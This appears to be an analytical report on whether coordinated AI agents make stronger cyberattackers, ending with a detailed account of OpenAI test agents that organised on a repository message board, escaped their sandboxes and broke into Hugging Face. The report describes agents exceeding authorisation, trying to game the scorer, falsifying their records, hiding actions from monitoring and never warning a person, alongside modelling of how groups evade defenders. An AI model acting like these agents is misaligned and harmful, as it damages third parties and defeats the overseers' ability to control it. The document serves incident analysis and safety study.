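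Fixes made by AI companies also do little to stop attackers who run their own agents. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that training a model to behave well and restricting what it can reach don't help when the person running it wants to cause harm. For that case, they want better defences at organisations that might be attacked and more ability to recover afterwards.

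## Does dividing the work make agents more capable attackers?

Fifty agents can do more than one, if only because they make more attempts. To test whether dividing the work helps, an experiment should compare a group with the same number of separate agents, or with a lone agent that has an equal computing budget. Few hacking experiments do this. Most of the evidence comes from finding software flaws, which is only one part of an attack, and from ordinary tasks such as searching the web. The benefit also depends on how well a lone agent does, because a group can add little to an attack that one agent nearly always completes.

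### What one agent can do

AISI has also run stronger models, each as a lone agent, through "The Last Ones", its 32-step simulated attack. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts, and got through 22 steps on average, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 then completed it in two of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives later, higher figures for both models, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes AISI's result for an early version of that model.

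| Model | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first result | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, later result | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5, early version | 8 |

Ten attempts is a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 45% would succeed three times or fewer in about a quarter of ten-attempt tests, and six times or more in about another quarter. The smaller differences in the table may therefore be due to luck, but luck is a less convincing explanation for the rise from two to eight.

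Long attacks magnify small differences in skill. If all 32 steps were equally hard, an agent that got past each step 96.3% of the time would finish the attack about three times in ten (0.963³² is about 0.3), while one that got past each step 99.3% of the time would finish about eight times in ten. Computing power also matters. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt and thinks allowing more would improve the results further.

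Basic defences make the attack harder. AISI's "Doing Life" network resembles The Last Ones but has antivirus software on every machine, no outdated protocols and traffic that an intruder can't secretly alter. No model had completed it when Anthropic published the Opus 5 results in July 2026. Opus 5 came closest, reaching step 22 of 23 in its best attempt. In both simulations the agent starts with access to the network, and nobody responds when it sets off an alarm.

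CyScenarioBench, a test by the security company Irregular, is more realistic in that respect. Its security monitoring responds to the intruder, and its simulated employees differ in how alert they are. On nine of its scenarios, Opus 5 averaged a 33.7% success rate, and Anthropic's more capable Mythos 5 averaged 47%.

OpenAI has since released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but its attacks on fully hardened targets failed.

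An attacker doesn't need a group of agents to get through a small, weakly protected network, and can try again after a failure. If the attempts are independent and nobody reacts to them, an agent that succeeds three times in ten has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Ten agents that never communicate would have the same chance with one attempt each, so ten agents that share results have to do better than 97% before their success is evidence that dividing the work helps.

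### Finding flaws together

Anthropic has come closest to a direct test, in the same study as its experiment on conflicting instructions. It asked 45 agents to find flaws in 15 open-source software projects, and gave each agent its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum. The agents could choose where to search and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic had independent agents search assigned parts of the projects' core code.

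With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 9.9 per million, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3.2 per million. But roughly half of the group's flaws were outside the core code, where the independent agents had no instructions to look. Counting only flaws in the core code, but still all of the group's tokens, lowers its rate to about 4.9 per million. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this measure, which seems fair because a rate based on 21 flaws could easily be off by a quarter or more.

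The group also had more freedom and more tokens, either of which could explain its larger total, so the experiment doesn't show that the forum made agents better at finding flaws. A cleaner test would compare the group with 45 agents that could search anywhere and had the same number of tokens but no forum. The model seems to matter too, because a group of Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws.

The agents in the group did work differently, building their own tools and beginning to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Although the group found many more flaws in total, it found only 12 of the 21 that the independent agents had found. With Opus 4.8, the two methods had three flaws in common, according to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a commentary on the study. Using both methods would probably find the most flaws. Anthropic predicts that specialised, coordinated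 groups will eventually outperform uncoordinated searches, but its results don't yet establish that.

Finding a flaw is also only part of a break-in, because the attacker must then exploit it to control the program. Models can be about equally good at finding flaws but differ widely in their ability to exploit them. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 found a flaw that could at least crash the program in 79.4% of targets and Mythos 5 in 80%, but Opus 5 gained full control in only four cases, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. In another test, which used known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 87.2% of trials and Mythos 5 in 90%, but Opus 5 produced a complete working attack in 52.4%, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5. A group of agents that finds more flaws might therefore gain little if none of its members can exploit them.

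Anderson accepts that groups and individual agents found similar numbers of flaws for the same number of tokens, but he expects coordination to help more in a real attack. Any agent that reads a piece of code can find a flaw contained within it, but an intruder often has to combine weaknesses in different places. Anderson says current models rarely make such connections unprompted, even when they can follow the reasoning once asked. If one agent tells another what kind of weakness to look for, the pair might find a combination that each would have missed alone. This argument is plausible, but he gives no measurements to support it.

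In 2024, Zhu and colleagues tested a team of GPT-4 agents in which a planning agent sent specialists to look for different kinds of flaw in websites. The team succeeded more often than a lone GPT-4 agent at exploiting flaws that nobody had described to the agents. GPT-4 is now so far behind current models that the result is mostly of historical interest.

### Faster work, at a price

The Opus 5 system card also compares groups with lone agents on two tasks unrelated to hacking. In BrowseComp, agents search the web for obscure information. In ProgramBench, they receive a finished program and its documentation, and write new code that behaves the same way. Anthropic tested both teams of equals with one agent as the lead and groups in which a lead agent created helpers as needed.

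A team of ten agents scored 93.6% on BrowseComp, 3.1 percentage points above the best lone agent. A team of five was 5.6 times as fast as a lone agent limited to 10 million tokens, and a team of ten was 5.9 times as fast, so doubling the team made it only about 5% faster. Five agents wouldn't normally work more than five times as fast as one. Part of the speedup probably arose because Anthropic limited each team member to 1 million tokens, while the lone agent could keep working for much longer.

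On ProgramBench, a team of five agents was 2.2 times as fast as one agent at reaching a score of 0.6, which means that their code passed 60% of hidden tests on average. If all five worked throughout, they used about 2.3 times as much agent time (5/2.2). The arrangement with helpers was slower than the team for most of the test but got the highest final score. Anthropic attributes the extra speed to agents working at the same time and using more tokens.

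Groups of agents may do well on tasks in general largely because they use more computing. Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool* quotes an earlier Anthropic blog post, which says that such systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". An attacker with stolen accounts may not care whether a group succeeds through cooperation or just by using more tokens, but a defender should, because blocking messages between agents would do little against an attack that depended on tokens alone.

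Kim and colleagues gave groups and lone agents equal token budgets, so extra tokens can't explain their results. On planning tasks, every kind of group did worse than a lone agent, by 39% to 70%. Groups also struggled with jobs that needed many tools. Kim and colleagues attribute this to splitting a fixed budget, which leaves each agent with too few tokens to use a complicated set of tools well. Hacking needs many tools and has steps that depend on earlier ones, so both results suggest that groups would be bad at it. However, a single step may involve examining hundreds of machines, accounts or possible flaws, and agents can easily divide that search.

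They also found that extra agents tend to hurt performance when a lone agent already succeeds more than 45% of the time, which would suggest that a group would help little on The Last Ones. A group might still help on Doing Life, which no lone agent has completed. However, the lone agent in Anthropic's BrowseComp test already scored about 90%, and a team still did better. The team may have done better because it used more tokens, so the 45% rule is a poor guide to an attacker who can keep adding agents without splitting a fixed budget among them.

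Adding agents to a group can eventually lower its performance. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested groups of agents that all used the same model, on subjects including abstract algebra, formal logic and philosophy. With Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy on reasoning tasks peaked and then fell sharply as more agents joined. Accuracy on knowledge tasks held up better in larger groups. With models about a tenth of that size, adding agents only lowered performance. All of these models are weaker than the ones attackers can now get, and the tasks were much shorter than a hacking campaign.

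Specialisation does not always require several agents. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), a single agent with a library of specialised instructions, or "skills", performed nearly as well as a group while using far fewer tokens and less time. The agent chose skills less reliably once the library grew past a certain size, especially if some of them were similar. Sorting the skills into categories reduced the problem. An attacker could therefore get some of the benefit of a team of specialists from one agent with a skill library.

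### Passing on each success

Sharing helps most when one agent's success lets the others skip work they might have failed at. Suppose an attack has *k* steps that must happen in order, and each attempt at a step succeeds with probability *p*.

First take 50 independent agents that get one attempt at each step and drop out when they fail. One agent completes the attack with probability *p*ᵏ, so the chance that at least one of *n* agents does is

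1 − (1 − *p*ᵏ)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.1 and *k* = 4, each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of finishing, and the chance that at least one of the 50 finishes is about 0.5%.

Now suppose the agents share every success. All 50 try the first step, and if any of them succeeds, all 50 go on to the second. The chance that at least one agent succeeds at a given step is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. The group has to manage this four times, so its chance of finishing is

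(1 − 0.9⁵⁰)⁴ ≈ 98%.

The difference grows quickly with the number of steps:

| Steps | 50 independent agents | 50 agents that share each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 39.5% | 99.0% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 98.0% |
| 8 | 0.00005% | 96.0% |

Sharing makes no difference when a job has only one step, because the job is over as soon as any agent succeeds. Searching for separate flaws is much like a one-step job, which may be why Anthropic's two methods did about equally well in the core code. An attack is more like the bottom rows of the table when one agent finds a password, a second uses it to reach another machine, and a third finds a flaw there. In the July attack on Hugging Face, agents used exploits that others had shared, and Anderson thinks they might otherwise have failed.

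The group does better mainly because a success by any agent lets all of them advance. The comparison also slightly favors the group because it can make up to 200 attempts, while the independent agents make about 56 between them on average, since most drop out after one. About 180 independent agents would make 200 attempts, but their chance of success would still be only about 2%.

A lone agent can also keep its progress, though, if it can retry a failed step. With up to 50 attempts at each step, it has exactly the same 98% chance of success as the group. It needs about 40 attempts on average, one after another, while the group usually finishes in four rounds of 50 attempts. The group is about ten times as fast but uses about five times as many attempts. In this example, dividing the work saves time, but it affects the chance of success only if something stops the lone agent from retrying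 successfully. The agent might run out of tokens, get locked out after a few failures or keep repeating the same mistake.

The benefit of sharing also shrinks as agents improve. If each attempt at a step succeeds half the time, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 50 independent agents completes all four steps, so sharing can add at most four percentage points. If no agent has the skill for one of the steps, *p* is zero for that step and the group fails, whatever its size. Sharing helps most with attacks that are difficult but possible for one agent.

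These figures assume that agents share perfectly, that their attempts are independent and that nobody is defending the target. Real groups don't fully meet the first two assumptions, and the third is false if the target has a competent defender.

### Fifty agents with five ideas

Copies of a model often try similar approaches, so 50 attempts may amount to far fewer distinct ones. If the 50 agents try only five different approaches to each step, and each approach has a 10% chance of working, the chance of completing all four steps falls from 98% to (1 − 0.9⁵)⁴, or about 3%.

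Agents also duplicated work when Anthropic told a group of them to work together and each create something impressive. More than half chose to build one of two kinds of program. Although they could communicate, those with similar projects ran into similar failures. A shared forum reduces duplication only if agents use it to choose different tasks, as they did to some extent when they specialised during the search for flaws.

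Sharing results spreads mistakes as well as successes. Suppose 2% of failed attempts look like successes, and the group acts on the first success anyone reports and can't turn back. About 15% of the reported successes would be false, and the chance of completing four steps would fall to roughly 51%. Independent agents can make the same mistakes, but each mistake affects only the agent that made it.

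Better models are harder to mislead. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four simulated scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent had no warning that any scout might lie. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a careful agent could catch the liar by comparing them. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even when that rate was higher, while the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell as low as 62%. A group of attackers could also check important findings before acting on them, as several did in the campaigns of 2026, but every check uses time and tokens.

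Communication also adds to the agents' work. If 50 agents each post a 200-token note at every step and read everyone else's, they read 50 × 49 × 200 = 490,000 tokens per step. With 500 agents, the total is nearly 50 million, about a hundred times as much reading for ten times as many agents. A coordinator can reduce the reading by passing on only what each agent needs. Agents can also lose track of what the others are doing. Kim and colleagues cite research in which agents' pictures of their shared environment overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions.

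Coordination is harder when agents depend on one another's work, as Anthropic found when it asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. With 80 agents, the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few made it into the game because they often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly by having each agent keep to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 got most of its changes accepted while its agents also worked on one another's files. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

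Attacking a network may require less of this close cooperation than writing a program does. Agents can use a stolen password without having agreed on anything else. But agents exploring the same network can still get in one another's way, for example if one changes an account that another needs.

### Racing the defenders

Speed matters much more when someone is trying to stop the attack. Anderson points out that agents working in parallel can take more actions before defenders respond.

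Suppose that each attempt in the four-step example takes 15 minutes, that agents can repeat failed steps, and that the defenders shut the intruder out after two hours. A lone agent has time for eight attempts and needs four successes, so its chance of finishing is 0.5%. If 50 agents work independently, the chance that at least one finishes in time is about 22%. Fifty agents that share each success would almost certainly finish, probably in an hour. Without the deadline, a lone agent could do nearly as well as the group.

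But a group is also easier to detect because it makes more attempts. Suppose instead that there is no deadline, but every attempt has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm that immediately ends the attack. A lone agent that makes one attempt at a time, with up to 50 at each step, now has about a 67% chance of finishing. The group makes about 200 attempts and has about a 13% chance. It could improve its chance by making fewer attempts at once, but it would be slower.

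A company that takes days to investigate an alert is in the first situation, and one that automatically cuts off a suspicious account is closer to the second. The July attack generated thousands of recorded events and still reached Hugging Face's internal systems, so a noisy group can succeed against a defender that reacts slowly. Stealth may also improve more slowly than other hacking skills. Irregular measured a sharp increase in overall ability from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but the evasion score rose only from 51% to 52%.

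None of the experiments above compares a group with a lone agent on equal budgets against a defender who responds. AISI plans to add active defences to its simulated networks. If it also runs groups of agents there, it could measure how much they gain from their speed and how often their extra noise gets them detected.

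## Do agents organise attacks that nobody asked for? The Hugging Face case

Agents have done so at least once. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents spent days breaking into Hugging Face, although their instructions were to attack only the practice program they had been given. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also worked on. Hugging Face pieced together its own timeline from the traces the agents left.

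The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must turn the flaw into a working attack. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a secret string, known as a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw can't be used to do what the task requires, but nobody had told the agents which ones.

OpenAI ran these agents in sandboxes with no direct internet access. They could install software through a package repository, a store of ready-made components, which OpenAI hosted on its own servers using Artifactory. Agents in separate sandboxes used the same repository, and for months OpenAI gave them the same credentials for it.

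### Notes in a package repository

The agents began leaving each other notes for reasons unrelated to hacking. On May 12, during a training run, an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it left a note in the repository asking for it. The next day other agents found notes like this one and began adding their own. Their shared credentials let them read and write files, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw to do this. By May 26, some agents had used a flaw in the repository to reach the internet, partly by using information from the notes.

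On June 26, agents taking the ExploitGym test gave themselves administrator rights over the repository. For the next eight days they ran their own commands on it and used the message board to share credentials and results. Late on July 4, they generated so much activity that the repository became unavailable.

That outage was an accident, since nothing suggests that the agents were trying to take down a service they relied on. It resembles the Anthropic experiment in which agents jammed a queue by sending requests too often. Only OpenAI's own research depended on this copy of the repository, so the outage went no higher than step 2 of the disruption scale. OpenAI and METR describe no other outage in this case.

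OpenAI brought a rebuilt repository online on July 6, without the shared credentials and with the known flaws blocked. It resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8.

### How the agents divided the work

The main new message board began late on July 8, after an agent concluded that its task was impossible because the target program discarded the only data that the flaw affected. The agent had noticed traces of other agents in the repository and realised that it could leave messages in folder names, so it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

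OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Even if there were only 20,000, at most 6% used the board, so the case doesn't show that agents usually organise when they get the chance. However, most of the agents may never have come across the board.

About ten hours after the first request, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The first agent gave it a file of notes, and the second agent became the board's most important early coordinator. METR estimates that it issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Its share was closer to a fifth on July 9 and had fallen to about a twentieth by July 11, as other coordinators became busier. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that began with this coordinator.

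The group therefore combined two of the arrangements that Kim and colleagues tested: a coordinator with helpers and a board shared by equals. More than half of the messages passed on information or ideas, and only about one in twenty was mainly about coordination.

The agents developed rules for avoiding clashes. An agent could claim a shared file as its owner, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, the owner of an important file stopped responding after the file disappeared. Another agent had a copy. It announced a countdown and uploaded the copy when nobody vetoed the plan. When the owner returned, it thanked the other agent. The rules worked less well when an agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead. On July 13, after an agent accidentally posted as someone else, at least 19 agents began using digital signatures to prove who they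 were. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Some agents put their own tasks at risk to help the group. The agents were all trying to find out how the automated scorer worked, but it ran only after an agent had finished. A few agents therefore left behind small programs to report to the board after the agents' own runs ended. One program revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. The agent that left it could gain nothing from the report, and a fault in the program might have made the agent fail its task. An agent working alone couldn't have learned anything this way, however long it worked, because no other agent would have been there to read the report.

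Coordinators also had "recruiters" look for agents with little budget left and persuade them to try dangerous experiments. One agent volunteered for a test that might crash its machine. It never posted again, and the others warned everyone not to repeat the test. Another agent had a very large budget left but agreed to finish early under pressure from its peers. A third wrote "We should obey collective" while deciding whether to sacrifice its task.

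Much of this effort was wasted. Agents warned one another about waves of machine resets that didn't come when predicted, and sometimes undid one another's work. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. Their biggest mistake was to believe that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They believed this because their instructions restricted the methods they could use and a paper about ExploitGym seemed to describe such a check. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around the supposed check, and broke into another company in the process.

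METR thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. But METR also finds it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The agents were looking for a general way to fool the scorer, and they didn't find one in the period METR studied.

### Three days inside Hugging Face

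The agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of other models' attempts at similar tests, which could contain clues about the scorer. On July 9, they took over a testing application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone, and used it as a more convenient route to the internet. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board.

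Early on July 11 the same agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal some of their own credentials. A second agent confirmed that this worked and told the others. Within hours the share of the board's agents that had joined the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%.

METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them quickly joined it, though some may have done so only briefly. The overall share was lower, at about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board. Many of the others had probably finished before the attack started or arrived after it had died down, so the overall share probably understates how willing the agents were to join.

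That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on one of Hugging Face's live servers for the first time. That agent became one of the attack's main coordinators, and agents began to specialise in particular tasks. They went from that first server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. By early that morning, all eleven agents classed as the attack's leading coordinators had stopped. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that something outside the agents' control ended their runs. Activity fell sharply, partly because the agents had found little about the scorer. The remaining agents still downloaded a large private file later that day and Hugging Face's source code shortly after midnight. An attack organised like this can evidently continue without its coordinators, at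 least once the other agents have the credentials they need.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13 and later recovered about 17,600 of their actions, according to the timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The recovered actions begin on July 9 because the company also traced how the agents had used other organisations' systems to reach it. The agents averaged one recovered action every 22 seconds over the whole period.

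### What the agents took and what they left alone

The agents ran code on 41 production workers, the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service. They got full control of at least one underlying server and administrator-level access to a cluster, a group of servers managed together. OpenAI describes their initial access to that cluster as read-only, but in other clusters they created their own programs. They downloaded four private code repositories, some private datasets and a limited amount of internal data. They also collected credentials for the company's databases, cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging.

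The agents didn't destroy Hugging Face's systems or interrupt its service. One agent changed a private code repository and proposed adding the change to the main code, but the proposal was closed and the change never reached the live service. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public files. OpenAI says the agents' activity didn't affect OpenAI customers' data or the availability of its products.

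The agents could have done more damage. One of them found a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's worker machines. It decided not to do either because of the ethical risk, but it kept attacking the company. Another agent, or the same one given different instructions, might have decided otherwise.

The break-in therefore stayed at step 1 of the disruption scale. It probably did not cause serious harm, because the agents took a limited amount of data and Hugging Face could replace its credentials.

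The agents also attacked OpenAI. Starting on July 9, some tried to replace a trusted component of its hacking tests with a version they controlled, which amounts to a small supply-chain attack. They got their version into the repository, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other run used it.

### How the companies found out

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 and said that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

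On July 20, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored. It asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that two had already been cancelled in response to the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's repository server in its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

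It had missed several chances to find out sooner:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff or tools noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI's report describes none |
| June 27 | Agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced this to ExploitGym and the message board, but let the test continue |
| July 5 | The repository outage, then signs that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the repository and restarted the tests two days later |
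| July 19 | Unusual activity by accounts linked to the repository | OpenAI stopped the tests |

The responders on June 27 correctly identified the message board. But OpenAI says its incident response leaders didn't know that the board existed, or why communication between agents mattered, when it was repairing the repository on July 5 and 6. OpenAI admits that some early signs could have led to a faster response. This supports the critics who, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), blame many of the year's incidents on the companies' own security lapses.

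Even after the last alert, at 12:03 UTC on July 19, the agents moved faster than the people investigating them. Between then and 17:37, when responders began stopping the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a server and created a new administrator account. Agents using a different unreleased model had also found a signing key left behind by earlier agents, and used it to regain control of the repository even though the earlier runs had been ended.

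OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring finds something worrying. For serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. On that schedule, they would have paused the tests by about 13:03, well before the agents read the secrets.

### Why the agents did it

OpenAI and METR emphasise different motives. OpenAI says the agents were trying to steal solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. It had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour for new arrivals:

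| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Get shared systems or credentials | 66 |
| See what was there | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| Reset the target program | 25 |
| Help other agents or strengthen the group | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons, so both descriptions fit. When the model had to label each agent with one main reason, it picked the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully, but they suggest that most agents weren't simply following another agent's orders.

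The agents knew they had no permission. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no agents that believed the attack was a legitimate part of their task, although it searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, but ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did.

The agents sometimes set odd limits on what they would do. One agent found email credentials and asked the board whether it could write to a researcher to request access to a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that objected seems to have been the one that found the original way into Hugging Face.

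No agent warned a person. METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it but didn't look for one.

This was therefore an attack that nobody asked for. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack something, which makes the case less surprising than if they had been booking flights. But it had assigned each agent a target, and no person chose Hugging Face. The attack was also deliberate, because the agents discussed what they were doing, recognised that it was out of bounds and worked towards getting in.

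### What made it possible

OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, agents that kept working for a long time, and messages from other agents.

The evidence about impossible tasks is strong. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If that figure counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

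(93/198) ÷ (7/700) ≈ 47.

Some of the unsolved tasks may be solvable, but an agent that can't solve its task has much the same reason to look for another way to pass.

In training the main model, OpenAI had also emphasised persistence and working with other agents. About 95% of the agents in the attack used this unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to use the board, because they turned to forbidden methods after the permitted ones had failed.

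Training had sometimes rewarded those methods. In one exercise, an agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but the site offered no way to do this. The agent discovered that it could take full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. The model had also trained during the weeks when the first message board was in use.

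OpenAI thinks the habit of leaving notes came from teaching agents to use an official tool for working together. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly steady, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. Agents also took their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. One recognised that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

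OpenAI had also switched off its usual filters against dangerous hacking requests. METR didn't test whether the filters would have prevented the attack, but thinks they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

The organising seems to have been less rare than the attack, though OpenAI may be right that this exact combination was rare. The first note in May came from a training task that needed a protein file, not a hacking test. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least that month. The July case was new because a large group used a message board to break into another company.

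Nobody has rerun the test with one cause removed at a time. An agent with the same impossible task and training but no message board might also have tried to break into Hugging Face, so the record of the agents' actions isn't enough to determine how much each cause contributed.

### How far to trust the accounts

Outsiders can check the break-in better than the agents' reasons for it. Hugging Face rebuilt the attack from its own logs and from records on a machine the agents had used, and the stolen credentials matched those OpenAI found. There is also evidence for the flaws in the repository software, since its maker's release notes credit OpenAI with reporting eight of them (Willison, 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*).

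Almost everything we know about the agents' reasoning comes from material that OpenAI supplied. The three investigators, who included Ajeya Cotra, spent six days at the company over three visits. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and almost everything they read dated from July 7 or later. They didn't examine the notes in May, the later attack on OpenAI's systems, whether the agents had used the board to attack anyone else, or how training had produced the behaviour.

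OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. They admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their findings.

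An early set of about 285 transcripts held only around 30% of the relevant activity. After the investigators pressed for more, OpenAI supplied a much larger set. METR tested this set by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that wrote them. It traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them and nearly all the others to a likely author. METR believes the transcripts contain a little over 90% of the activity on the board, so it is unlikely to have missed much of what happened during the period they cover.

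The bigger weakness is that people read very little of this material. Many transcripts are millions of tokens long, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol search and summarise them. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR can't rule out that it misled them, though METR saw no sign of this. The model did make ordinary mistakes. It missed a large amount of data while preparing one chart, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When an agent disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine test, the summary didn't make the deception clear.

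METR warns that these habits could make the agents seem more honest and better coordinated than they were. The counts of agents and messages are unlikely to be much affected, because METR could check them with simple searches. Descriptions of motives, leadership and teamwork are more doubtful.

The agents may also have affected the evidence, because some learned to falsify parts of their own records. The only cases METR found were small tests by the agents, in about 7% of the transcripts.

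### Would the usual safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI says the attack reveals little about its public products, because customers use its models with protections that were missing from the test. Filters would have flagged the hacking tasks as high-risk. In an experiment after the attack, using the normal instructions and software of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, cut the agents' tendency to compromise systems outside their task to less than 1% of the earlier level. A second AI model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each case that OpenAI tried.

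OpenAI calls the last two results preliminary, and it ran the tests itself, already knowing what to look for. A reduction of that size would be valuable but might not be enough for very large groups. One per cent of the 700 attackers is seven agents, and in July a single agent found a way in, which hundreds of others then used. This calculation is crude, because seven agents might have given up without the rest of the group.

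Later findings give more reason for caution. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring between July 21 and August 11. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. They also found a possible way for Codex agents to escape their restrictions and use all of a user's permissions. According to The Insider, the researchers estimated that only 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic on its stronger models was subject to monitoring.

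OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified this. Most of their findings concern OpenAI's internal monitoring, so they don't show that the July attack would have got past the filters and instructions that customers' agents normally have. The possible escape from Codex's restrictions is more relevant, because OpenAI's claim relies partly on Codex limiting what agents can do.

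OpenAI also says its current internal monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the test, and on June 27 the staff on call let the agents continue even though they had an alert and knew about the message board.

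## Is coordination the cause, or would agents acting alone do the same?

In 2026, agents working alone also broke into systems that nobody had asked them to attack, so unrequested attacks don't require coordination. But coordination could make such attacks more frequent, longer or able to reach more systems.

### Break-ins by agents working alone

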